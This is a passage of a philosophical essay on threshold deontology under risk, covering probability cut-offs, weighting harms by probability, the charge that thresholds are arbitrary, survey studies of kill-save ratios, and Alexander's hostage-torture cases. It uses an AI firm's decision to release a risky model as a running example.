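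Tarsney also shows that absolutists who permit even small risks of killing are led to a conclusion they must reject. Suppose someone may run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people in different places may each do the same. Presumably, one person may also do it a thousand times over her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one master button with the same effect. She is then 99.996 percent likely to kill somebody, and on average she kills ten people. It is hard to see why it should matter if only the master button exists, or if she knows that exactly ten people will die, or knows their names. The argument ends with killing ten people to save ten thousand, which no absolutist can accept. A threshold deontologist can accept it because a thousand people are saved for each person killed.

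### Who could complain?

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended the cut-off against Jackson and Smith by arguing that we owe the constraint to particular people. Each skier can object to being shot if he is too likely to be innocent, but there is no further person who bears the combined 7.84 percent risk and can object to it. This fits the way we think about criminal courts. A court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people over the years, but we don't abolish it for that reason, so long as each defendant gets the benefit of a high standard of proof.

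Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, tests this reply with an imagined virus. City officials tell you that if you drive to the store for running shoes, your car will release a virus that moves around the world very fast. At any moment exactly one person on Earth isn't immune, and the virus will almost certainly reach and kill someone within the hour. Your chance of killing any particular person is about one in seven billion, far below any sensible cut-off, but you plainly may not buy the shoes. As with McCarthy's chemical in the river, spreading the risk of a death over many people doesn't make it acceptable to impose.

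The reply is even weaker against a danger that would strike everyone at once. If an AI system has a 4 percent chance of killing all of humanity, each person's own risk is 4 percent. That is under the 5 percent cut-off, so nobody has a complaint, and the constraint is no stronger than if the system threatened a single person. Huemer gives a similar example with a 10 percent cut-off. A soldier can end a just war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by bombing a building of five hundred people who have a 10 percent chance of all being innocent. The individualist view forbids the shooting but can allow the bombing. Defenders could point out that the number of expected deaths still counts against the bombing or the AI system, but it counts only as it would for a consequentialist, without the extra protection of a constraint.

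The reply also doesn't help if the same people face the danger twice. The two skiers are different men, each with his own 4 percent risk. If a firm releases two systems that each have a 4 percent chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 7.84 percent risk, and Jackson and Smith's paradox returns. Huemer notes that repeated risks to one person are a gap in the individualist view, though perhaps a tolerable one because such cases are rarer. But such cases are the norm for AI systems that endanger everybody.

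### Choosing a cut-off

A cut-off would be easier to accept if there were a reason to put it in one place rather than another. Tarsney offers a reason for putting one at 50 percent, based on a principle of decision theory called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. It is then hard to see a good reason for picking the other option.

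Suppose you have tickets to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. For an absolutist about promises, breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon, and keeping one is better than any amount of fun. If the chance that you promised is exactly 50 percent, the two options compare like this:

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as… | breaking a promise | painting, having promised nothing | the game, having promised nothing | keeping a promise |
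|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so you should paint. At 49 percent this is no longer true. The game then has a 51 percent chance of being at least as good as an innocent afternoon at the game, while painting has only a 49 percent chance. The argument also works if promises have a very large weight instead of an infinite one, so threshold deontologists can use it.

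However, the argument sets only a minimum standard. In its simple form, it applies the same cut-off to white lies and killings, and it doesn't rule out sentencing a defendant who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent, or taking a one-in-a-thousand risk. Tarsney leaves deontologists free to add stricter rules, and mentions a further result on which the cut-off falls, even close to zero, for someone who is uncertain enough about everything else that bears on the choice.

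Other philosophers set a very low probability cut-off and let people ignore any possibility below it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) gives several reasons against this. In one example, the cut-off is 0.3 percent, and two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test identical missiles that each have a 0.4 percent chance of malfunctioning and hitting civilians. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other, and each of these accidents has a 0.2 percent chance. Doris may therefore ignore both accidents and fire, but Boris may not. Under such a rule, a firm could ignore almost any disaster by listing enough different ways for it to happen.

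A rule that lets people ignore small risks also lets them ignore how bad the harm would be. If a driver may ignore the tiny chance of hitting someone on the way to work, he may also drive a car rigged to set off all the world's nuclear warheads if it hits someone. Barrington suggests instead multiplying the seriousness of each possible breach of duty by its probability, ruling out any act whose total is too bad, and choosing the act with the best expected results from the rest. This could rule out driving the rigged car even when the chance of hitting someone would be acceptable in an ordinary car.

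### Weight times probability

Once probabilities and seriousness go into the same sum, it is natural to ask whether a cut-off is needed at all. The main alternative drops it. If a sure breach of a constraint counts against an act with a certain weight, then a probability *p* of a breach counts with *p* times that weight. Huemer recommends this to moderate deontologists, and McCarthy measures the burden of a risk in much the same way. In terms of the threshold ratio, an act with a probability *p* of killing *n* people has to prevent *m* deaths, where

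*m* ≥ *k* × *p* × *n*.

At a *k* of 50, shooting a skier who has a 4 percent chance of being innocent is permissible only if it saves at least 50 × 0.04 = 2 people, and it saves ten. Shooting both skiers has to save four people and saves twenty. The paradox disappears because the required benefit and the actual benefit grow together. This view also implies a limit on the probability, so nobody has to choose one. With ten lives at stake, you may shoot as long as the chance that the skier is innocent is no higher than 20 percent. With fifty at stake, you may shoot even if you know he is innocent, because that meets the threshold ratio of 50 to 1.

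An absolutist can't use this method. Multiplying an infinite weight by any nonzero probability gives an infinite result, so the slight risk of killing someone on a trip to the shops would weigh as heavily as a murder. Tarsney is suspicious of the method even with finite weights, and thinks it gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. That seems too harsh on a view with a *k* of 50, which still forbids the surgeon in Transplant from operating.

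The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more careful defense in *Duty and Doubt*. Deontologists have been wary of decision theory because it is usually justified by its long-run payoff, which sounds like letting the ends justify the means. Lazar argues that they need only accept that we can compare the strength of our reasons and that we should weight each reason by its probability. They can reject decision theory's further rule that we must always choose the option with the highest expected value.

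Lazar also thinks that if multiplying seems to give the wrong answer, the weights are probably wrong. For instance, it is worse for a soldier to kill an innocent person if she thought he was likely to be innocent than if she thought he was very unlikely to be, because taking the bigger risk shows him less respect. If the weight of a wrong rises with its probability in this way, doubling a risk can more than double the case against taking it, and a single *k* for all probabilities is too simple.

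Tenenbaum rejects this approach. An investor who wants as much money as possible has good reason to multiply returns by their probabilities, but a deontologist isn't trying to bring about as much honesty or respect as possible, so it is unclear what the product would measure. If lying to someone is disrespectful, it isn't obvious that a one-in-ten chance of lying is a tenth as disrespectful. Tenenbaum also describes a boater who can rescue three people in the bay on the left or three in the bay on the right, with a 97 percent chance of arriving in time on the left and 98 percent on the right. It seems permissible to flip a coin and give both groups a fair chance, but multiplying the number of people by the chance of reaching them favors the bay on the right.

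Tenenbaum's alternative has different rules for different kinds of act. One forbids killing, another forbids endangering someone's life except for a very significant good, and another permits trivial risks for small goods. Whether an act counts as endangering someone depends on more than the odds. Tenenbaum drives badly and shoots far worse, so he might be likelier to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten meters away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him. Under these rules, people should also consider what they can find out. A host who doesn't know whether her guest is a vegetarian should ask rather than work out the odds and start cooking. A firm with months to spare should likewise run more tests before it relies on its engineers' estimate.

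These are good reasons not to rely only on the product of probability and harm, but they are less helpful when the danger is large and nobody can remove the uncertainty. A one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million deaths both count as "endangering", and Tenenbaum's rule doesn't specify how much more good the riskier release would have to do. Tenenbaum agrees that extra risk can't make an act easier to justify, but the firm needs to know how much harder it becomes. Multiplying probability by harm gives a rough answer.

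### Thirty-five releases

AI companies release one model after another, and Häggström points out that the risks add up. Suppose each new model has an independent 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Every model would pass a cut-off of 5 percent per release, but the combined risk would exceed 5 percent with the third release. By the thirty-fifth it would exceed 50 percent, since the chance that none of the thirty-five ends in catastrophe is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent. To keep the combined risk of all thirty-five below 5 percent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.15 percent.

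This result depends heavily on the risk of each release being independent of the others. The 2 percent might instead be the engineers' doubt about whether the whole family of models shares a fatal flaw, which the first release would reveal. Thirty-five releases would then be hardly more dangerous than one, and each safe release would be good evidence that the next will be safe. But if every model is more capable than the last and can fail in new ways, earlier successes are much weaker evidence, and the risk per release may well rise.

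The difficulty arises with other cut-offs too. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, imagines a society that can secure its future happiness by running a small risk, every week, that an innocent child will live in torture. Each week's risk is below the limit, but the combined risk eventually exceeds it. Lee-Stronach proves that a theory with a fixed limit on what any act may risk can't meet four modest demands together: to give a verdict on every act, to permit some risks, to forbid some acts that aren't certain to do wrong, and to treat morally equivalent acts alike. The same problem arises if the limit is on expected harm instead of probability, so Barrington's filter also needs some way to deal with a series of small risks.

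One response is to deny that a series of acts is morally equivalent to its parts. Tenenbaum describes a man who brings his dog to work, where a colleague he can't identify has a dangerous allergy. She would have a reaction only if the elevator broke down with her and the dog inside. An occasional ride is fine, and if she did have a reaction, he could honestly call it a tragic coincidence. Then he becomes the elevator operator and rides up and down all day with the dog. Each trip is as safe as before, but he can no longer use that excuse. He has adopted a policy, which is a different act from a single ride and needs its own justification. In the same way, a firm that plans a long line of models has to justify the plan.

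A fixed budget of risk makes more sense for all AI firms together than for each firm separately. Huemer considers a limit of this sort for criminal trials and finds it absurd. If each juror has a personal budget, the standard of proof depends on which trials the jurors have sat through before. Separate budgets for firms have a similar problem, because a firm that had used up its allowance would have to stop while a newcomer with an equally dangerous system could go ahead. If all juries share one budget, a defendant may go free because of other juries' recent verdicts. A shared budget is more reasonable for AI, since the same public bears the risk from every firm.

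A further question is whether past risks should count against the next one. *Ethics and Expectations*, by Lazar, describes a runaway trolley and a lever that sends it, at random, either to a track where it stops or around a loop that brings it back to the lever. Each time it takes the loop, it kills whoever is there, and a villain then ties new victims to the track. Suppose there are five people on the track ahead, one on the loop and nobody on the stopping track, and the odds are even. Someone who pulls the lever every time will kill one person on average (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), which is much better than five. But if she is unlucky and the trolley loops five times, five people are dead and she faces the same choice she faced at the start.

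Some philosophers of war would set a limit on acceptable deaths at the outset and forbid any more once it is reached. Lazar (2016) discusses a similar repeated gamble in *Anton's Game* and calls this too severe, since one bad result could rule out the next gamble even if its odds were no worse than before. If past deaths needn't count against the next attempt, it is hard to see why past risks that harmed no one should.

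A board should therefore count the combined risk of all thirty-five releases before the first one, because committing to the whole series means accepting a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. After thirty-four safe releases, it only has to decide whether to take the remaining 2 percent risk. That risk is still large if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because at a *k* of 50 the release would have to save as many lives as there are people alive.

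## Is every threshold arbitrary?

If the firm's release would save twenty lives for each expected death, it is permissible when the threshold *k* is 10 and forbidden when *k* is 50. Nobody has shown which number is right. Ellis (1992) argues in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* that no reason could determine the number. Alexander argues that deontologists have no good reason to add a threshold at all.

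### From one hostage to four hundred

Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill a hostage unless you murder somebody else. Act 1 is this murder, which would save one person. Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400, where the terrorists have hijacked a plane carrying four hundred people. Threshold deontologists think Act 1 is wrong, and we can suppose they think Act 400 is permissible, so the verdict has to change somewhere in between.

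According to Ellis, this commits threshold deontologists to four claims that can't all be true: (1) there is some number of hostages at which the murder stops being wrong; (2) no one can specify that number without being arbitrary; (3) that number separates right from wrong; and (4) the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

Much of the argument is about the second claim. Ellis thinks any number would be arbitrary because the two considerations are incommensurable, meaning they can't be weighed on a common scale. A deontologist holds that murder is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, whereas the hostages' deaths count because we aim to prevent harm. Ellis contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit on an empty road to get a heart attack patient to the hospital. People may disagree about how fast he may go, but they know how to think about the question, because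 speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, and he is speeding for the same purpose. A deontologist's ban on murder doesn't serve a further goal, so it gives us nothing to measure the hostages' deaths against.

A common response is that such questions call for good judgment and have no formula. Ellis regards this as bluff, because judgment needs reasons to weigh, and nobody has given a reason to set the threshold at 27 hostages rather than 26. Some people believe that a fetus becomes a person at a precise moment that we can't identify. Ellis thinks this belief is mistaken but makes sense, since there may be truths about persons that we don't know. There may also be an undiscovered reason for a threshold of 27 deaths, but it is much harder to imagine what we could still learn about those deaths that would supply it.

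Nagel's idea of a moral blind alley doesn't avoid the problem. If murder is always wrong but is sometimes a wrong that one has to commit, there must still be some number of hostages at which one has to commit it, and any number seems as arbitrary as before.

Ellis is right that nobody has a formula, but the claim of incommensurability would also rule out comparisons that people make easily. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to pull a child out of a pond, but not to save a dollar on the bus fare. Both cases weigh a duty that isn't about results against results, and hardly anyone has trouble with either, though we may be unable to explain how we make such comparisons.

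### Are thresholds an afterthought?

Alexander suspects deontologists of adding thresholds only to escape counterexamples, a complaint that would stand even if everyone agreed on a number. A threshold lets them avoid saying that the authorities must let the city burn, but nothing in their account of why killing is wrong gives a reason to expect one. If the surgeon's victim has a right not to be used, the surgeon uses him just as much whether his organs save five people or a million. Alexander's hostage cases are meant to show a separate problem, that thresholds give absurd results near the threshold.

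Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter of a book on Alexander's work that Heidi Hurd edited. He points out that deontologists already have to explain why constraints override consequences below the threshold. He answers that the more stringent obligation prevails. On this account, the surgeon's obligation not to kill is more stringent than any obligation to save five patients, but the obligation to save a million lives is more stringent than the obligation not to kill, so it prevails by the same rule.

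This answers Alexander well. The wrong to the victim doesn't shrink as the number of lives at stake rises, but the case for saving them keeps getting stronger and eventually outweighs any constraint of limited strength. That limited strength already implies a threshold, so nobody has to add one. An absolutist can deny that the strength is limited, but then has to explain why even a slight risk of killing someone on a trip to the shops doesn't outweigh everything else.

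Moore's answer helps less against Ellis. As Moore recognizes, "stringency" needs a definition that doesn't beg the question. If we define a constraint's stringency as the number of lives it takes to override it, then the rule that the more stringent obligation prevails is circular, because we must already know which obligation prevails to know which is more stringent.

### How strong is a right?

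In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson argued that the worse an infringement would be for the person who holds the right, the more stringent the right is. This explains why it takes more to justify killing someone than punching them on the nose, and we can apply it without first deciding how many lives would justify either. But it only ranks rights, so it doesn't settle whether saving fifty lives is enough to justify infringing the right to life, or whether it would take five thousand.

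Samantha Brennan's account of thresholds, as Cook describes it, sets three requirements for justifiably infringing a right. The total at stake must be large enough for the right in question. A beneficiary's loss counts toward that total only if it reaches some minimum, so preventing any number of minor headaches could not justify a murder. At least one beneficiary must also have as much to lose as the person whose right the act infringes.

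Cook objects that the last requirement has strange results. Suppose a million people will lose their thumbs unless you cut off one person's arm. Losing an arm is worse than losing a thumb, so Brennan's account forbids cutting off the arm, however many thumbs are at stake. But if one other person would also lose an arm, the million thumbs count. Cook would rather count every loss, including the headaches, and accept that some count for very little.

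Whoever is right about thumbs, Brennan can't use the last two requirements to answer Ellis. Every hostage has a life at stake, so both requirements are met from Act 1 onward. Only the first requirement could separate Act 1 from Act 400, and Brennan's account doesn't specify the total.

The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina took a more mathematical approach in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), where they treat thresholds as functions. The threshold ratio is a simple example. A slightly more general function would also require a fixed surplus of lives, *d*, so that an act that kills *n* people has to prevent *m* deaths, where

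*m* ≥ *k* × *n* + *d*.

If *d* is zero, only the ratio of people saved to people killed matters. If *k* is 1, the act has to save at least *d* more people than it kills.

Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that a linear function can fit our moral judgments. We might think it permissible to kill ten innocent people only if that saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But at that ratio, it would be wrong to use an atomic bomb that kills ten million people and saves the human race, which Wonnell puts at seven billion, because the bomb would have to save ten billion. The example isn't quite fair, since the ten million would presumably die anyway, but the difficulty remains if they live somewhere the disaster won't reach. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, nobody may ever kill more than about a thousandth of humanity, even to save all the rest.

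A curved function could avoid this result by letting the required ratio fall as the numbers grow, but deontologists would then have to defend the shape of the curve as well as its starting point. Writing the threshold as a function clarifies what a given number implies, but someone still has to choose the number.

### Vague or arbitrary?

The most popular reply to Ellis is that the boundary is vague. A man with no hair is bald, and if we add hairs one at a time, he eventually isn't, but no single hair makes the difference. Perhaps no single hostage makes the difference either. In that case, Ellis's first claim is false, because there is no exact number at which the murder stops being wrong.

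Ellis grants that wrongness might fade gradually, and suggests a case that falls between Act 56 and Act 57: murdering someone to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he thinks gradual change doesn't make the threshold's location any less arbitrary. Red also shades into orange, and any exact line between them is arbitrary, but it must fall within a narrow band because people agree about what is clearly red and clearly orange. Ellis sees no reason why the blurry band for murder should run from about 50 to 60 hostages rather than from 7 to 20.

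Philosophers have the same dispute about moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Many theories say that moral status requires enough of some capacity that comes in degrees, such as rationality. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes two faults that such a threshold might have. It is vague if, for some degrees of the capacity, there is no fact about whether they are enough. It is arbitrary if we lack sufficient justification for putting it at one level rather than another. The voting age shows why people find vagueness reassuring. A voting age of three is obviously too low and one of thirty too high, and we can perhaps narrow the range to between 16 and 21. Picking 18 then seems harmless.

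The paper gives two reasons why this isn't enough for moral status, and both apply to killing. First, a blurry band has edges too, and a case just inside the band hardly differs from a case just outside. Second, a vague rule is more acceptable when little depends on it. Parents can tell a child to play outside until it gets dark, but we expect a rule about who may be killed to be more precise.

Its own solution is to accept that the threshold is arbitrary and make less depend on it. Two beings just on either side of the line should differ only moderately in moral status, and large differences should come from being far from the line. Threshold deontologists could say something similar. If *k* is 50, killing one person violates that person's right when it saves 49 people but only infringes it when it saves 51. But the first killing needn't be much worse than the second. The victim loses just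 as much in both cases, and on Cook's view the second killer also owes regret and reparations.

One reason to prefer a sliding scale to a fixed threshold is that it avoids large jumps in how many people one may kill. With a fixed threshold of a thousand deaths, one more person in danger could turn a ban on killing anyone into permission to kill nine hundred. If the threshold is instead a ratio of lives saved to people killed, one more life saved never makes that much difference. But killing still goes from forbidden to permitted at some point, and a person who has to choose needs to know which it is.

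### A range of permissible choices

Cook replaces the tipping point with a range. For example, Acts 1 to 49 might be forbidden, Acts 50 to 100 permissible but not required, and every act beyond that required. Inside the range, committing the murder and refusing to commit it are both permissible. Cook holds that this is a definite answer, so the range is different from vagueness. The proposal matches many people's feelings about such cases, but it replaces one boundary with two, and Ellis can ask for a reason for each.

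Cook agrees with Ellis that no principle can weigh a constraint against consequences. He proposes to find the boundaries of the threshold range by asking people. The range begins where people on average become unsure what to do, and it ends where they become sure that preventing the disaster is right. In Cook's view, moderate deontology is a theory of common-sense morality, so what people think after careful reflection determines the boundaries. The boundaries might differ between cultures.

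Alexander anticipated this reply in 2008. Even if almost everyone's intuition favored a threshold of 56, he wrote, he would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should decide the matter. Ellis thinks unanimous agreement on fifty would be mysterious if nobody could give a reason for it. He also objects that people must be able to criticize the morality of their own group. Cook answers that they can, because a group's judgments may change as its members learn more and argue with each other.

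That answer is only partly convincing. If nothing favors 50 over 60, it isn't clear what the members would argue about. And if the group's considered judgments make a threshold correct, a society that came to accept killing one person to save two would make such killings permissible. Cook admits that low thresholds in some cultures would be a problem and leaves it for later work. It seems better to treat people's judgments as fallible evidence about where the threshold lies.

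### What people think about killing some to save more

Psychologists have collected some of this evidence. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave 110 people a story about a man named Harry, whose plan to save people from a terrorist attack works only if bystanders die. Each participant read one version of the story and rated whether Harry should go ahead.

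| Harry's plan | Share who thought he should act |
|---|---|
| Kill 99 people to save 100 | 27% |
| Kill 1 person to save 2 | 48% |
| Kill 1 person to save 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 person to save 2 | 81% |

A consequentialist who counts lives would approve all of these plans, and an absolutist would reject at least the first three. Neither would change their verdict if a plan saved a hundred people instead of two. The rise from 48 to 80 percent therefore suggests that around a third of people have a threshold between two and a hundred lives saved. This estimate is rough because fewer than thirty-five people read each version.

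Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues argue in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that a consequentialist can't explain the pattern by saying that killings are much worse than other deaths, because the terrorists' victims would be killed too. However bad each killing is, two are worse than one, so a consequentialist should already accept Harry's plan to save two people.

The results also bear on the choice between *k* and *d*. Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both save one extra life, but on a scale from −5 to 5 the first plan got an average rating of −2.2 and the second 0.1. A follow-up study kept the ratio at two to one and varied the numbers. Support was 49 percent for killing one to save two, 48 percent for killing ten to save twenty, and 59 percent for killing a hundred to save two hundred, but the differences were not statistically significant. People seemed to care about the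 ratio and not the surplus. Nelkin and colleagues think this may be rational, because killing a hundred to save two hundred looks like the same one-for-two trade made a hundred times. Results from such small numbers can't settle Wonnell's doubt about ratios when most of humanity is at stake.

Support was much higher in a story where a missile is about to hit a house and Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. When the rocket would kill one person to save two, 80 percent thought Bob should fire. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because this story is more concrete. But the stories also differ in that Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, while Bob's rocket would save the house even if the field were empty. Walen argues that people have weaker claims against harm as a side effect, which would predict the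 same result, and we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

These findings are awkward for Cook. In a larger study of the missile story, with 616 participants, 72 percent thought Bob should fire even when he would kill four people, on average, to save five. If popular judgment sets the threshold, *k* for this kind of killing is no higher than 1.25. But Cook says a theory needs a high threshold to count as deontology, and his example was 50 to 1. Either common sense is less deontological than he thinks, or quick answers to an online survey aren't the considered judgments he had in mind.

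The same study found that people responded to a 1 percent chance of killing a hundred people about as they did to the certain death of one. This fits with multiplying a harm by its probability. But in a study of 603 people about uncertain benefits, 84 percent thought Bob should fire when the lives saved were certain, and only 40 percent did when he had a 1 percent chance of saving a hundred times as many. If people judged the firm's release in the same way, they would give the small chance of disaster its full expected weight but discount the drugs that might never work.

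Other experiments find more approval when more lives are at stake, but they are harder to interpret. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, varied the ratio of people killed to people saved while giving some participants a distracting mental task or little time to answer. Approving a sacrifice usually takes mental effort, but when killing one person would save five hundred, these constraints no longer made much difference. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of these scenarios the victim would have died soon anyway, so killing him shortened his life only slightly. They add that earlier experiments, including one by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon in 2006, used scenarios in which killing someone would avert a catastrophe. Approval in such a case doesn't show whether the threshold is far lower.

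The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, as the number of lives saved increased, the probability of judging the utilitarian option acceptable rose from 38 to 50 percent, while the probability of choosing to do it oneself rose from 30 to 58 percent. With the most lives at stake, people were more likely to choose the act than to judge it acceptable, and it isn't obvious which answer would reveal their threshold.

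None of these experiments locates a threshold. Ryazanov's participants each saw only one ratio, so their answers don't show where any of them would change sides. Researchers would have to ask the same people about many ratios. *Moral judgment reloaded* provides a set of dilemmas partly for this purpose, but it groups them by the number of people saved (5 to 10, 11 to 50, 100 to 150, or "thousands"), so it could locate a threshold only roughly. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, also warns against reading moral theories into such answers. Someone who approves a sacrifice may be relying on ordinary moral ideas without being committed to utilitarianism. Likewise, someone whose answers change with the numbers may have no settled threshold.

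### Clear cases without an exact line

Nobody has found a way to defend an exact number, and Ellis may be right that nobody will. Some cases may still be clearly on one side or the other. If saving more people never makes a killing harder to justify, anyone who condemns the surgeon but would let the authorities save the city must accept that the verdict changes somewhere in between. To show that there is no threshold, a critic has to reject one of those two verdicts. Many people are more confident of both than of Ellis's premise that nothing arbitrary can separate right from wrong.

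Other theories also have trouble drawing lines. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent has to say who counts as innocent. You may kill an attacker to save your own life, but not a man who won't stop standing on your gouty foot. Ellis doubts that anyone can say how serious a threat has to be without secretly appealing to consequences. Some consequentialists have to say how good an act's results must be for the act to count as right. Alastair Norcross argued that any such threshold would be arbitrary, and that consequentialists should only rank acts as better or worse. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that Norcross can't justify the claim that the choice of threshold will always be arbitrary.

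Ellis, too, wants to keep a middle ground between absolutism and consequentialism, both of which he finds hard to believe. He suggests thinking of moral requirements as an extension of the law. Legislators can use a law's aim to decide roughly where a line should go, and within that range they may pick a point arbitrarily, since there is nothing more to get right. This makes the arbitrariness harmless, but it creates a serious problem for deontologists, because murder would then be wrong because of some aim the prohibition serves, and no longer in itself.

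But people can use Ellis's suggestion to make public rules without giving up deontology. Some possible releases are easy to judge. One that would cause more deaths than it prevents fails at every *k* of 1 or more, and almost everyone except absolutists would accept one that would save a million people for each expected death. The firm's 20 to 1 lies in between, where reasonable people disagree. A legislature could choose a number there, much as it chooses a voting age, and everyone would have some reason to follow it as a shared rule. Wonnell warns that even governments could abuse this freedom, because so much is unsettled about which acts a constraint covers and when it can be overridden. A firm that sets its own threshold has the same freedom, and if it already knows its ratio is 20 to 1, it can easily persuade itself that *k* is 15.

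## Do thresholds give absurd results in cases close to the line?

Suppose a legislature chose a number, and everyone accepted that torturing one innocent person is permissible only if at least 100 lives are at stake. Alexander uses this figure in three cases about a terrorist and his hostages, which are meant to raise problems for any exact threshold, however well chosen. Cook quotes the cases and tries to answer them.

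### Ninety-nine hostages left

A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in several places, each with a bomb that will explode at noon. The police have caught his mother, who had nothing to do with the plot, and they believe he will give in if they torture her. If the threshold for torture is 100 lives, they are allowed to torture her, and they begin on live television. After a while the terrorist calls, asks them to stop, and tells them where to find one hostage. That leaves 99 lives at stake, which is below the threshold, so the police have to stop.

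Alexander concludes that the police have in effect tortured someone to save one person, which the threshold forbids. He also concludes that the other 99 hostages served only as counterweights, because their danger helped to justify the torture but they gained nothing from it.

Cook answers that a hostage's life has weight because she matters for her own sake, so counting her isn't treating her as a mere weight. He adds that the dam is a poor comparison, because no hostage was "on top" and the terrorist could have given up any of them. That is fair, but the 99 would still have a complaint if the police let them die. Cook's more important reply is that the police shouldn't stop torturing him. He regards the torture as one process, justified throughout because it will save all 100. He holds that if the terrorist gives up fifty hostages and then refuses to say more, the torture was never permissible,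 even while it was working.

This lets the police continue after the first hostage is released, but the same problem can arise later. Suppose the terrorist has released 40 hostages when one of the remaining 60 dies of a heart attack. The torture can now save at most 99 people, so by Cook's account it was wrong all along and must stop, and the other 59 hostages die. Or suppose the first hostage escapes through a window instead of being released. The police would then have to stop, although the same 99 people are in danger and the mother faces the same pain as if the terrorist had released that hostage.

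In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan defends a different approach to a similar problem in war. He thinks we should judge proportionality by looking forward and generally ignore past harms. So a war that has already done as much harm as its just cause could justify, and has not succeeded, need not end for that reason. He allows a possible exception for past losses that success would partly redeem. Cook might appeal to that exception, since the mother will have suffered largely for nothing if the police stop, but it would be strange to tell her that her past suffering is a reason to make her suffer more.

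The AI firm's release shows why the test should count only the benefits and harms still to come. Suppose *k* is 20, so the release just passes, with twenty thousand lives saved for a thousand expected deaths. Some years later the drugs have saved nineteen thousand people, and the firm discovers that the whole one-in-a-thousand risk still lies ahead. Keeping the system running would save another thousand people and cause a thousand deaths on average. If the firm could treat the release as one continuous act, the lives already saved would allow it to leave the system on, but clearly it should switch it off.

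Looking forward doesn't always mean that the police must stop when 99 hostages are left, because part of the torture is over too. Suppose it takes one minute of torture to free each hostage. After the first hostage is freed, 99 minutes and 99 hostages remain. On a sliding scale, a shorter torture is a lesser wrong and has a lower threshold. If the threshold falls in proportion, 99 lives are enough to justify 99 minutes, and the police may continue to the end. The heart attack is no longer a problem either, since it means one minute less of torture.

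This answer is better than Cook's, but it assumes that the wrongness of torture is proportional to its length, so that saving one life is enough to justify torturing an innocent woman for one more minute. Many deontologists would reject that. If even a short torture must save 100 lives to be justified, the police must stop after saving the first hostage. They can foresee that they would save only one person, so they are not permitted to begin. This avoids the result Alexander feared, in which the police torture someone to save one person. But it still seems strange that they could save 100 hostages held in one room and not 100 held in different places.

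### The man in the wheelchair

In another of Alexander's cases there are only 99 hostages, all near a single bomb, so the police are one short of the threshold for torture. A man in a wheelchair is far enough away to survive the explosion, though it might injure him. The police trick him into coming closer, to a spot he can't leave in time. Now 100 people will die at noon, so the police torture the terrorist's mother. The terrorist reveals where the bomb is, and everyone survives. The trick may have left the man better off, since he no longer risks an injury.

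Cook replies that it was wrong to lure the man, although the torture became permissible once he was there. The luring saved 99 people from death, not 100, because the man wouldn't have died if he hadn't been lured. It also used him as a means of making the torture permissible. A hundred lives are only just enough to justify the torture, so they can't justify the luring as well. With a million lives at stake, Cook thinks it would be permissible for the police to do both.

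That deals with the wrong to the man, but it doesn't help the mother. She loses her protection because the police wronged somebody else, who may well forgive them. Cook also counts a long torture as one act but the luring and the torture as two, though the police planned them together. Judging the whole plan against leaving everyone alone would be better. The plan tortures an innocent woman to save 99 people from death and one from a possible injury. That falls short of the threshold, so the police are not permitted to start.

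A threshold gives people a reason to enlarge the emergency that would excuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word "avoision" for a similar manipulation, in which people exploit distinctions such as the one between doing and allowing to achieve permissibly what morality would otherwise forbid. A threshold deontologist needs a rule against counting dangers people created themselves toward the threshold.

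An AI firm could enlarge an emergency without tricking anyone into danger. Suppose *k* is 50, so the firm needs to save fifty thousand people and expects to save only twenty thousand. It gives hospitals a harmless trial version of its system, and they let go of the staff who used to do the same work. Another thirty thousand people would now die if the trial ended without a full release. The firm can truthfully say that fifty thousand people depend on the release. But thirty thousand of them were safe until the firm made the hospitals dependent on its system, so it should help the hospitals rehire their staff.

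Alexander points out that the man in the wheelchair might have agreed to move closer if the police had asked, expecting that they would then save everyone. But he and Cook both think that people who volunteer for danger can't count toward the threshold. Otherwise a crowd could take away the mother's protection by walking up to the bomb, and her right isn't theirs to give up. On Cook's view, the police therefore gain nothing by asking the man honestly, while tricking him makes the torture permissible. If the police can't count him in either case, they have no reason to prefer the trick.

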